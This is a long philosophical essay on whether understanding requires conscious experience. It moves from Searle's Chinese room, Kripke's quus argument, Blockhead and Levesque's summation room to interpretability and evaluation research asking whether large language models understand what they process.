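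An example in the Encyclopedia separates experience from the ability to respond more clearly. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer "12", but your experience is of hearing and understanding a question about the sum of 10 and 14. If experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question, and your answer was wrong for the question you thought you heard but happened to be right for the one you were asked. If your ability to respond determines what you understood, you understood the question and had a strange experience. The second description seems better if you keep giving correct answers.

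Horgan and Tienson could reply that Wittgenstein is attacking a different view. They are talking about the experience of thinking the thought itself, whereas a formula or a feeling of ease is something that may accompany a thought. On their view, you can't take the content away and leave the experience behind, so B can't have the experience of understanding the series and then get it wrong. But when B confidently writes 40, he may insist that it was just like the times he was right. To keep their view, Horgan and Tienson must say that his experience was different and that he couldn't tell.

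In Wittgenstein's example, B may have no special experience when he understands the series, but he is awake and looking at the numbers. So someone could accept everything Wittgenstein says about B and still believe that only conscious beings can understand.

### 68 + 57

Saul Kripke developed Wittgenstein's remarks on rules into a more radical problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that, if you want to use "+" as you always have, you should answer 5. He claims that you used to mean not addition but "quaddition", whose symbol is read as "quus":

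x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic's suggestion is absurd, but Kripke asks what fact about you makes it false. Your past answers don't make it false, because they fit both functions. Nor does the fact that you learned addition by counting objects in two heaps, since the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

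The natural answer, and the one we would expect from a functionalist, is that you were already disposed to say 125. Kripke makes three objections. First, your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you aren't disposed to give any sum for them, even though they have one. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry the 1 will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If his dispositions determined what he meant by "+", he would mean some other function and 115 would be correct. Third, being disposed to answer 125 doesn't explain why you should give that answer.

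Against quus in particular, a functionalist can reply that people who add on paper go column by column, without checking whether a number is 57 or more. A person or a machine that followed the quus rule would need that extra step, and we could look for it. This is a good reason to say that you weren't following a procedure for quus. It doesn't deal with the man who forgets to carry, because the mistake is part of *his* procedure. To call it a mistake, we need to know already that he is trying to add. Kripke makes the same point about machines. We can't work out from a calculator's behaviour which function it is meant to compute unless we know when it is malfunctioning.

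Kripke argues that consciousness doesn't solve the problem, though Searle might hope it would. Suppose you had a special feeling, like a particular kind of headache, whenever you thought of the plus sign. You couldn't use the feeling to decide whether to answer 125 or 5. You had it only with numbers below 57, where addition and quaddition give the same answers, so it might just as well have accompanied quaddition.

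Horgan and Tienson would say that there is something it is like to mean plus, just as there is something it is like to think about rabbits, and that it is nothing like having a headache. This is harder to believe about plus, because someone who thinks about undetached rabbit parts is thinking about parts at that moment, whereas plus and quus differ only in sums you weren't thinking about. Your experience last week would have to favour 125 over 5 as the answer to a sum you had never considered, and likewise for infinitely many other sums. Perhaps conscious thought can do this, but saying so only restates the problem unless someone explains how.

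Kripke's solution, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about one person considered alone. We say that a child means addition by "+" when her answers agree with ours often enough and she accepts correction. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues similarly that no fact about a language model in isolation could give it a place in a practice where people hold each other to what they say.

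If meaning depends on a community, then Searle is right that no program is sufficient for understanding by itself, but neither would a brain be, and the reason would have nothing to do with consciousness.

### Part, cause or accompaniment

The claim that understanding requires experience may mean that experience is *part* of understanding. If so, a system without experience doesn't understand anything, however well it reasons, just as a drawing without colour isn't a colour drawing. Searle needs something like this claim if he wants to infer a lack of understanding directly from a lack of consciousness. He also has to adjust it to allow for a sleeping Chinese speaker, who still understands Chinese although she is having no conscious thoughts about it. If he says that she could have such thoughts when she wakes, he faces Schröder's objection again.

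They may instead mean that experience is needed to *cause* understanding. Bourget calls consciousness "the engine of reason", and he cites patients with brain damage who have no visual experience of an object. Information about the object still guides their movements, but they can't use it in reasoning. This suggests that in people, information has to become conscious before they can reason with it freely. But it doesn't follow that only experience could make such reasoning possible. Bread dough usually needs yeast to rise, but baking soda can raise a loaf too. To rule out a machine on these grounds, Searle would have to show that no process without experience could have the same effects, and this depends on how consciousness works in the brain rather than on what "understanding" means.

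Or experience may only accompany understanding in human beings, as warmth accompanies the light from an incandescent bulb. Warmth is a sign that such a bulb is on, but an LED can give light while staying cold. In that case, the man in the room may reasonably take his lack of any experience of understanding as a sign that he doesn't follow the Chinese story, but we could conclude nothing from the same lack in a machine.

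Strawson's example of the two listeners doesn't show whether the French speaker's understanding-experience is part of his understanding, helps to produce it, or merely comes with it, because he would have the experience in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, we would need someone who could do everything the French speaker does with the news, but without the experience.

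## If understanding is hidden, what could behaviour show?

We normally judge what people understand by what they say and do, so we could meet someone who talks sensibly about the news without any experience of understanding it, and never notice. According to the other minds reply, an objection Searle reports hearing at Yale, your only reason to believe that your Chinese neighbour understands Chinese is her behaviour, so if a computer passes the same tests, you should say that it understands Chinese too.

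Searle answers that the problem is what he is attributing to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argues that what he attributes can't be just computation and its output, since these can exist without the mental state. He adds that cognitive scientists assume that minds exist and can be known, as physicists assume of physical objects.

Searle is right to separate a thing from the evidence for it. Smoke is evidence of fire, but a theatre's smoke machine can make smoke without fire. However, he needs a case where we know the output came without understanding, and the Chinese room provides one only if nothing in the room understands Chinese. Supporters of the systems reply deny this, so his answer won't persuade them.

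The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that what we take for granted is sometimes false. We may assume that people understand because this helps us predict what they will do, an approach Dennett calls the "intentional stance". If so, the same assumption might be just as useful with computers.

### Dogs, robots and Martians

Searle credited dogs and apes with mental states because of their behaviour and their similarity to us. With an alien, we might have only the behaviour to go on. Suppose a visitor with no eyes, nose or skin learns Chinese, orders a hamburger and complains when it arrives burnt. Her behaviour makes no sense unless she understands the menu, but her body is nothing like ours.

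If Searle required both grounds, he would have to deny that she understands. He doesn't want to, because he allows that Martians with quite different brains might have intentionality. But he would stop crediting a robot with understanding once we learned that it ran on a formal program. So on his view, behaviour creates only a presumption of understanding.

We couldn't apply this sensible rule to the alien with any confidence. Finding that her brain runs a program wouldn't count against her, since Searle thinks our own brains run any number of programs. To show that she doesn't understand, a scientist would have to show that the program explained everything she did and that her chemistry was irrelevant. Nobody knows which parts of our own chemistry matter for understanding, so the scientist wouldn't know what to look for in hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that reserving judgement until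 after a brain scan or a post-mortem could offend aliens, which may be risky.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines Martians whose behaviour we can't tell from our own. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species think differently, as if their designers had chosen different engineering options. For example, one designer might have built a mind that draws conclusions directly from English sentences, while the other built one that first translates each sentence into an artificial language with a clearer logical structure. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent.

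He is writing about intelligence, meaning thought or reason, but denying that the Martians understand what they read would be just as chauvinistic. His example is also awkward for Searle, because it describes both species as if they ran programs. If that were a reason to deny that the Martians understand, it would also be a reason to deny that we do.

### What would understanding be for?

Searle's position seems to make it hard to see what understanding contributes to a person's life, because it allows that a machine could match everything a person does without understanding anything.

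Philosophers sharpen this worry with zombies, imaginary creatures that look and behave like normal people but have no conscious experience. If understanding requires experience, as Searle came to think, then a zombie who gives you perfect directions to the station doesn't understand a word she says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, predators, mates and fellow tribe members couldn't have told zombies from people who truly understood, so natural selection couldn't have done so either. The objection runs roughly as follows:

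1. Natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects how well creatures survive and reproduce.
2. A creature without understanding could behave exactly like one that understands.
3. So understanding makes no difference to survival or reproduction.
4. Therefore natural selection can't have favoured it.

This would be embarrassing for Searle, who compares intentionality to lactation. It is easy to explain why mammals that produce milk leave more offspring.

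But the third step doesn't follow from the first two. Human blood carries oxygen with haemoglobin, while octopus blood uses a different protein, haemocyanin. Haemoglobin still does something for us, even though another protein can do the same job. An ancestor of ours with too little haemoglobin ran out of breath, because she had no haemocyanin to make up for it.

Understanding could have helped our ancestors in the same way. A woman who didn't understand a warning about a lion had no rule book in her head to produce the right response instead, so she would have stayed where she was. Searle can therefore hold that understanding produces the right responses in people and that a different mechanism produces them in a machine.

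Searle can give this reply because his zombies would have to differ from us physically. Some philosophers imagine zombies that match us atom for atom, but he would have to say that these creatures, like the swampman, understand everything we understand.

With this reply, Searle could also answer the other minds reply better than he did. Your neighbour has a brain like yours and shares your ancestry, so her speech probably comes from the same kind of process as yours, but a computer's designers may have found another way to produce the same words. Searle still has to say what the difference is.

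### A machine with a reply for everything

Some reasons to distrust behaviour don't depend on Searle's view of the brain. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by searching for key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would find "father" and might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark or use a stock reply. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

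ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, so a defender of behavioural tests could ask for a longer conversation or a better judge. Block considers a proposal that doesn't depend on a judge. It defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including those nobody ever makes.

He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence. In a conversation of limited length, a person could type only finitely many things. The programmers list every possible opening remark and store a sensible reply to each. After each exchange, they list everything the person could type next and store a reply to each of those, and so on until time runs out. The resulting tree contains a sensible conversation for every choice the person could make. The machine only has to find its place in the tree and print the next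 reply.

In teaching slides, Grant (2022) quotes Block's verdict that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, many people regard this example, known as "Blockhead", as a decisive objection to the idea that the right behaviour is enough for a mind.

Blockhead also shows that having the right answers ready for other cases isn't enough for understanding. If the story had the customer leave a large tip, Blockhead would say that he ate his hamburger, and if it had him storm out, Blockhead would say that he didn't. But it would look up the two answers separately, and nothing it did with one story would affect what it did with the other. The programmers did whatever thinking went into the answers when they wrote them.

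In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends the opposite verdict. He imagines replacing a brain with a huge set of spreadsheets. A computer finds the current signals from the body's senses in the first column of a sheet, sends the muscles the signals in the second, and opens the sheet named in the third. If the entries are right, the body behaves just as it did before. Pelczar argues that a system whose outputs depend on its inputs as your brain's do has your beliefs and other cognitive properties, whatever happens in between. If so, understanding is not something hidden that the spreadsheets could lack. Most people will find this harder to accept than Block's verdict, but a strong reaction to an imaginary machine is no better evidence here than it was in Searle's room.

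*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine isn't intelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One weakness in that behaviour is that a table written last year couldn't usefully answer a question about this morning's news. A more basic difficulty is that nobody could build the table.

### The summation room

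Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, shows that such tables quickly become impossible. He imagines a man who can't add, alone in a room with a book. People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back the totals.

Book A works like Block's machine. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man uses the first number on the list to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and carries on until he reaches an entry that gives the total. Levesque says the man is not adding, any more than he would be if he phoned a friend for the answer.

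There are 10^10 possible ten-digit numbers, counting those that begin with zeros. The number of possible lists is therefore

(10^10)^20 = 10^200,

and Book A needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store 10^120 entries. Levesque allows for 10^100 atoms, and even then the book can't exist. A partial copy wouldn't help. He put the limit of what engineers could build at about 10^20 entries, and the chance of finding a random list in a book of that size would be one in 10^180.

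Book B is more like a pamphlet. It has a table for adding two single digits, along with rules for working through the columns. To add 27 and 58 by such rules, the man would look up 7 and 8, find 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. He would then look up 2 and 5, find 7, add the 1 he carried, and write 8 in front of the 5. Levesque also describes books with larger tables, which the man uses in much the same way:

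| Book | Sums in its table | Entries | What the man does, according to Levesque |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Two one-digit numbers | 100 | Adds |
| D | Two two-digit numbers | 10,000 | Adds |
| C | Two ten-digit numbers | 10^20 | Adds |
| A | Twenty ten-digit numbers | 10^200 | Looks up the total |

A man with Book D treats each pair of digits as a single digit in base 100, which is unusual but still addition. Books B, C and D all break the problem into smaller ones and combine the results, and a small change would let each handle longer lists. Book A can't be adapted this way. Levesque argues that any book that works must contain a method of addition, because no feasible book can store all the totals. He thinks unrestricted conversation is far more complex than adding twenty numbers, so a trick is even less likely to produce it.

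This changes what we can learn from behaviour. If a stranger can correctly total whatever lists we choose, we can be sure that she, or whatever is helping her, has a method. It doesn't refute Block's claim about what intelligence is, because Blockhead, if it could exist, would still be a counterexample to the view that intelligence requires only sensible replies.

Levesque argues for the stronger conclusion that a man who memorised a feasible rule book for Chinese would himself understand Chinese, which would defeat Searle's answer to the systems reply. To support this, he claims that a man who memorises Book B really knows how to add, even if he has never heard of addition and the book disguises the digits as unfamiliar symbols. The man needn't realise what he knows, just as Bob can speak French without knowing that it is Alice's first language.

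This is plausible for addition, because we count almost any general method of finding totals from the digits as adding, but it is less plausible for Chinese. With the digits disguised, the man could total a restaurant bill without knowing that it had anything to do with food or money. Searle denied that the man would understand Chinese whatever program he followed, even one full of methods like Book B's rather than a table of answers.

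Levesque describes a book that would teach the man Chinese. It tells him to translate each question into English, think of an answer and translate it back, with the help of a large manual of vocabulary and grammar. But the method works because he already knows what the English words mean, and Levesque admits that AI researchers need something closer to a book that teaches Chinese as a first language. He gives no reason to think that a man who memorised that book would run home if he heard in Chinese that his house was on fire.

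### Sums in Chinese

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) applies a similar argument to the Chinese room itself. Someone outside could ask, in Chinese, for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite rule book can't list all the answers. It must contain an algorithm, a finite procedure that also works for sums its writer never considered.

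Levesque's twenty numbers fit on one page, and someone could read them out in Chinese. The argument therefore doesn't require infinitely many questions, which no real conversation could include, or a billion-digit sum, which a native speaker would also fail at.

Choi also estimates the size of a table for ordinary conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, strings of 100 words. Most of these are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 strings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

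Choi uses this difference between storing answers and working them out to define intelligence. A system's "intelligence density" is

log₂(number of independent outputs) ÷ length of the system's description in bits,

where outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict another. A multiplication table for single digits stores 100 products in about 700 bits, which gives a density of about 0.01. Adding about 100 bits of rules for carrying turns the table into a method for numbers of any length. By Choi's reckoning, its density is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising because the description stays the same. Extending the table instead would make the density fall towards zero. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit as the questions get larger, and merely memorises if it has to store each answer.

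The definition has some odd results. By this definition, a circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, because it needs more parts to handle longer ones. But the definition does fit one way we test understanding. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised the answers will set a question that isn't in the book.

Choi claims that this refutes Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, at least for subjects where we can specify which answers are correct. In those subjects, the right arrangement of procedures produces correct answers, and Choi identifies meaning with that arrangement. Searle would accept that the arrangement produces correct answers but not that it is the same thing as meaning, which is the point in dispute.

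Choi doesn't claim to have settled whether the room understands. The definition leaves out consciousness, and Choi reserves the word "understanding" for the ability to construct and change procedures, which Choi leaves for later work. A rule book that could answer any sum in Chinese would have to contain real arithmetic. Whether following that arithmetic amounts to understanding it depends on what kind of inner organisation understanding requires, which we can't learn from more correct answers.

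## Can understanding consist in functional organisation alone, and do language models have it?

Functionalists hold that understanding a story consists only in having the right inner organisation, but they disagree about what that organisation is, and so about which systems lack understanding. A functionalist can say that ELIZA understood nothing because it only searched for key words, and still credit a different program with some understanding. Searle, by contrast, wrote that his argument applied equally to Schank's programs, to ELIZA, and to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing coloured blocks in a simulated world.

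### What would count as failing to understand?

Schank's standard is the least demanding. By it, SAM understood a story if it built a causal chain of the events, such as "the hamburger was burnt, so the man got angry, so he left without paying". A program fails if it answers correctly without connecting the events, or if it connects them wrongly, for example by concluding that the man left because he had finished his meal. SAM met this standard for a few restaurant stories. In 1975 it would have failed on a story about a birthday party because it had no script for one.

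Simon and Eisenstadt used the term "empirical strong AI" for their claim that some programs understand by ordinary standards, presumably those a teacher applies to a pupil. In Searle's example story, a man is served a burned hamburger and leaves without paying or tipping. A program that could say the man didn't eat the hamburger, but couldn't retell the story or explain what the burning had to do with the tip, would fail by these standards, as a pupil would.

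SAM falls short of Rey's modest mind because it had no senses or goals. Blockhead, the machine with a stored reply to everything, falls short because it has no internal representations to translate a sentence into.

Philosophers who study knowledge have their own accounts of understanding, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply to AI in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Others emphasise the ability to handle new cases and to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands the hamburger story can explain why the waitress got no tip and say what the man might have done if she had apologised and brought him another. A person who has memorised many true sentences about restaurants but can't answer such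 questions doesn't understand restaurants very well.

A list of abilities wouldn't exclude Blockhead, but these philosophers can also require the answers to come from a grasp of how the facts are connected. Changing what the system represents about one fact should then change its answers about connected facts. This is a claim about inner organisation, so researchers who can look inside a system can test it.

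Searle would call anything that met these standards a simulation of understanding. The man in the room could draw Schank's causal chain as arrows between squiggles. He could also follow rules that an engineer would describe as "inferring" or "pursuing a goal", and Searle would take these descriptions no more literally than the claim that an automatic door "knows" when to open. But a functionalist who argues that language models understand must first show that they have the required organisation. If they only reproduce common sequences of words, they fail by functionalist standards as well as Searle's.

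### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrives at its answers. An individual unit in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs, so they built a second model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", units that are active only occasionally and often for an identifiable subject, such as Texas. They then mapped which features contributed to a given answer.

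In one test, the model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, but the map included an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", then led to "Austin".

A map like this is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing that model's internal activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had identified from a sentence about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

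The swap is much better evidence than the map alone. The Texas features might have been active whenever the text mentioned Dallas without affecting the answer. The swap shows that they do affect it, and in the way one would expect if they stood for a US state. It also helps answer Harnad's complaint that people read meanings into a machine as a fortune teller reads them into tea leaves. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured what the interventions did, so the results could have proved the labels wrong.

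They used the same method on the request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified maps. Other features kept track of the language. The researchers could change each part of the task separately:

- When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using.
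- When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot".
- When they replaced the features that kept track of the language, it gave the same answer in another language.

So the model has something like a single method for finding opposites, which it can apply to different words and express in different languages, rather than three separate lists. The shared features are still more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

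Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the sentences they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The examples therefore show that the model sometimes works this way, but not how often. To turn opposites into synonyms, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

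### 36 + 59

The same model adds numbers in an unusual way. Given 36 + 59, it follows two routes at once. One produces a rough estimate of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

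A wrong account of one's own method doesn't prove a lack of understanding. Most people who catch a cricket ball couldn't say how they judged where it would land. But the example shows that what a model says about its own thinking, including any claim to understand, is weak evidence. Sloman and Croucher made a similar point about Searle's room when they denied that the man inside was the final authority on what understood Chinese there.

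The features for addition also work outside arithmetic exercises. One of them, which responds to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, was active when the model predicted the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation contains no explicit sum, so the model had applied its method for adding to a case that doesn't look like "36 + 59". Ability accounts treat this kind of transfer as a sign of understanding.

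### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. At each level, a model connects more than at the level below.

They call the lowest level conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the different ways one thing can appear. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge whether the model received its name, a description in another language, or a photograph. The feature reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This mistaken answer shows that the feature affects what the model talks about.

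The middle level, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts and keeps those facts up to date. The main evidence comes from a small model trained on written records of Othello games. In this board game, players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move can turn over several of the opponent's discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square. The model was given neither the rules nor any picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

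Kenneth Li, one of the researchers, compares the model to a crow that has listened to two players calling out their moves. The crow begins to call out legal moves itself, and the players find seeds on its perch arranged like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position. Similarly, the researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

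The researchers' decoding program might have computed the position itself. Later researchers largely removed this doubt by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A much simpler decoder was then almost perfectly accurate, which left little for it to compute. However, an Othello board has only 64 squares and no hidden information, and the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz accept that success with Othello doesn't mean a model could keep track of the wider world.

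### A network that learned to add on a circle

The highest level is principled understanding, in which a model finds the principle behind many separate facts. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network only on sums that start again at 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 becomes 13, because the ordinary total is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

The network soon gave correct answers to all the sums in its training set but did badly on new ones, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers had penalised large connection strengths throughout training, which favours a compact method over a long list of memorised answers. They found that the network had developed a general method and then gradually lost the memorised sums.

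The method treats each number as a rotation. A full circle is 113 steps, so turning 55 steps and then 71 more leaves you at 13. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score, which is roughly the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

for several values of *k*. The cosine is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. A larger *k* corresponds to a circle that turns faster. The network used five speeds, but two are enough to show why it needs more than one:

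| Candidate answer to 55 + 71 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 61 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

The slow circle gives 13 and 14 almost the same score, and the fast one does the same for 13 and 61, but only the correct answer scores well on both.

In Levesque's terms, the network began with something like Book A, which lists every total, and ended with something like Book B, which contains a method. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the finished network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts under one principle and can apply that principle to new cases.

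But a clock also adds by rotation. If you move the hour hand nine hours from twelve and then five more, it stops at two. The same method works for any pair of numbers, so the clock embodies a principle that unifies all these sums, but nobody thinks it understands them. One could reply that the network found its method by learning from examples, whereas a clockmaker built the method into the clock. Understanding would then depend on a system's history, as meaning does for Dretske, and a perfect copy of the network made by accident would understand nothing.

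A better response is to require more for understanding than a single isolated principle. The little network can't use its sums to plan a meal or check a bill, and it can't work out what would change if the circle had 100 steps. Rey's modest mind could do such things, because its inferences serve its goals. The large models come closer to this than the clock or the little network, since Claude 3.5 Haiku used its addition features to work out the date of a journal article.

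### A committee without a chair

Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that language models generally understand what they write. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work at the same time, including memorised text, crude rules of thumb and general methods like the one for addition. They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another.

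A language model can contain a good method of reasoning and still give the wrong answer. Researchers found a mechanism in such models that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. For example, "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" imply that some apples are institutions (given that there are apples), but models are less likely to accept this inference than an equally valid one with sensible premises.

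People also rely on rules of thumb and make mistakes when premises are implausible. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models in that they can notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. If they are right, a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person, because it is harder to know which mechanism produced it.

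Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish the principles a model acquired in training from the ability to find a new principle on the spot. The usual test of this ability is a set of puzzles called ARC, which require working out from a few examples how one pattern of coloured squares becomes another. They report that language models typically do worse on these puzzles than people do. Leading models have since scored very high on the original set, which shows that they can solve such puzzles but not how they do it.

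### Defining a haiku and failing to write one

If someone can explain clearly what a haiku is, we expect her to recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is reasonable for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining haiku and when writing them. A small set of well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a "keystone", can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have.

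"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example or definition as right or wrong. A set of questions is a keystone if any *human* interpretation that gets them all right is the correct one. A system has "potemkin understanding", named after the façades built to look like real villages, if it gets the keystone right but its interpretation is still incorrect. Kripke's sceptic relied on the same gap between answering some questions correctly and having the correct interpretation. A few sums are enough to test whether a child can add, because children don't take "plus" to mean quus, a function that matches addition for small numbers but not for larger ones.

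To look for this gap, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging whether something was an example, producing an example, or editing one. The published error rate for judging examples is doubled so that 1 means no better than guessing. The table gives the actual share of wrong answers:

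| Task | Average of seven models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an example | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then acknowledged that they didn't rhyme. According to the ability accounts, GPT-4o didn't understand the rhyme scheme, or at best understood very little of it.

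A model might instead have a consistent but slightly mistaken idea of a concept. To check this, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in 32 per cent of cases, which a single mistaken idea wouldn't explain. The motley mix of mechanisms probably explains it, since the mechanisms that produce a textbook definition needn't be the ones that produce a poem.

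One weakness of the research is that it doesn't compare the models' scores with those of people who took the same tests. To answer the worry that their tasks were too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. This works for rhymes but is less convincing for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from an internet forum and experts supplied the correct answers. A person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well misjudge some of those posts.

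The models are also old. The most recent were from the generation of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, in early 2025, so we can't infer from these figures how often the models of late 2026 fail. There is no clear trend among the models tested either. o3-mini contradicted itself in only 1.5 per cent of cases, far fewer than GPT-4o. But in another test, where each model wrote new questions on a subject, answered them and marked the answers, o3-mini marked about 33 per cent of answers differently from what the researchers expected, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o.

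### Knowing why and knowing how

More recent work suggests that in practical tasks, too, language models can explain a problem correctly without being able to solve it, or the reverse. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models speed up computer programs and adjust the settings used to train other AI systems. In the task where the models could observe little of what determined the result, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the task where they could observe much more, the gap was 30 points in the other direction, because they often diagnosed the problem correctly and then failed to fix it.

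The explanations sounded equally coherent in both tasks. Chacón Sartori argues that a system should count as understanding only if its explanations are coherent and match what actually happens, and if it acts because of them. There were only two tasks, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, and the margin of error on the 61-point difference runs from 33 to 91 points. The requirement is still a good one, because a mechanic who diagnoses a worn belt and then replaces the battery may have learned to talk about engines without learning to repair them.

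Some failures by language models are weaker evidence against understanding than they look. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could say that the person would expect chocolate, but when the bag was transparent, it failed to recognise that the person would know it held popcorn. This looks as if the model had memorised the answer to a famous test. However, other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out that someone can see what is in a transparent bag. The model's difficulty was therefore partly with what transparency lets someone see, and not only with what people believe. A functionalist can take account of this, because understanding the story requires understanding both.

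### Swapping the man's numbers

Searle's rule book, which only matches squiggles with squoggles, is a misleading picture of how language models are organised. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", many of the same features activate as when it is asked in English or French, and these lead to an answer that it can give in any of the three languages. Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had criticised AI researchers for assuming that explicit rules could capture understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his work among the antecedents of the Chinese room. His objection was a serious one for SAM, because programmers wrote its script by hand, but it applies much less directly to a model whose methods developed in training.

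But Searle can replace the rule book with one that contains only arithmetic. The man multiplies and adds the model's numbers as instructed and eventually hands out the characters for "Austin". If a researcher replaces the numbers for Texas with the numbers for California while the man is asleep, he notices nothing the next morning and hands out the characters for "Sacramento", just as the computer did in the original experiment. Searle's opponents will say that the system represented one state and then another, but Searle will reply that neither the man nor anything else in the room knows what a state is.

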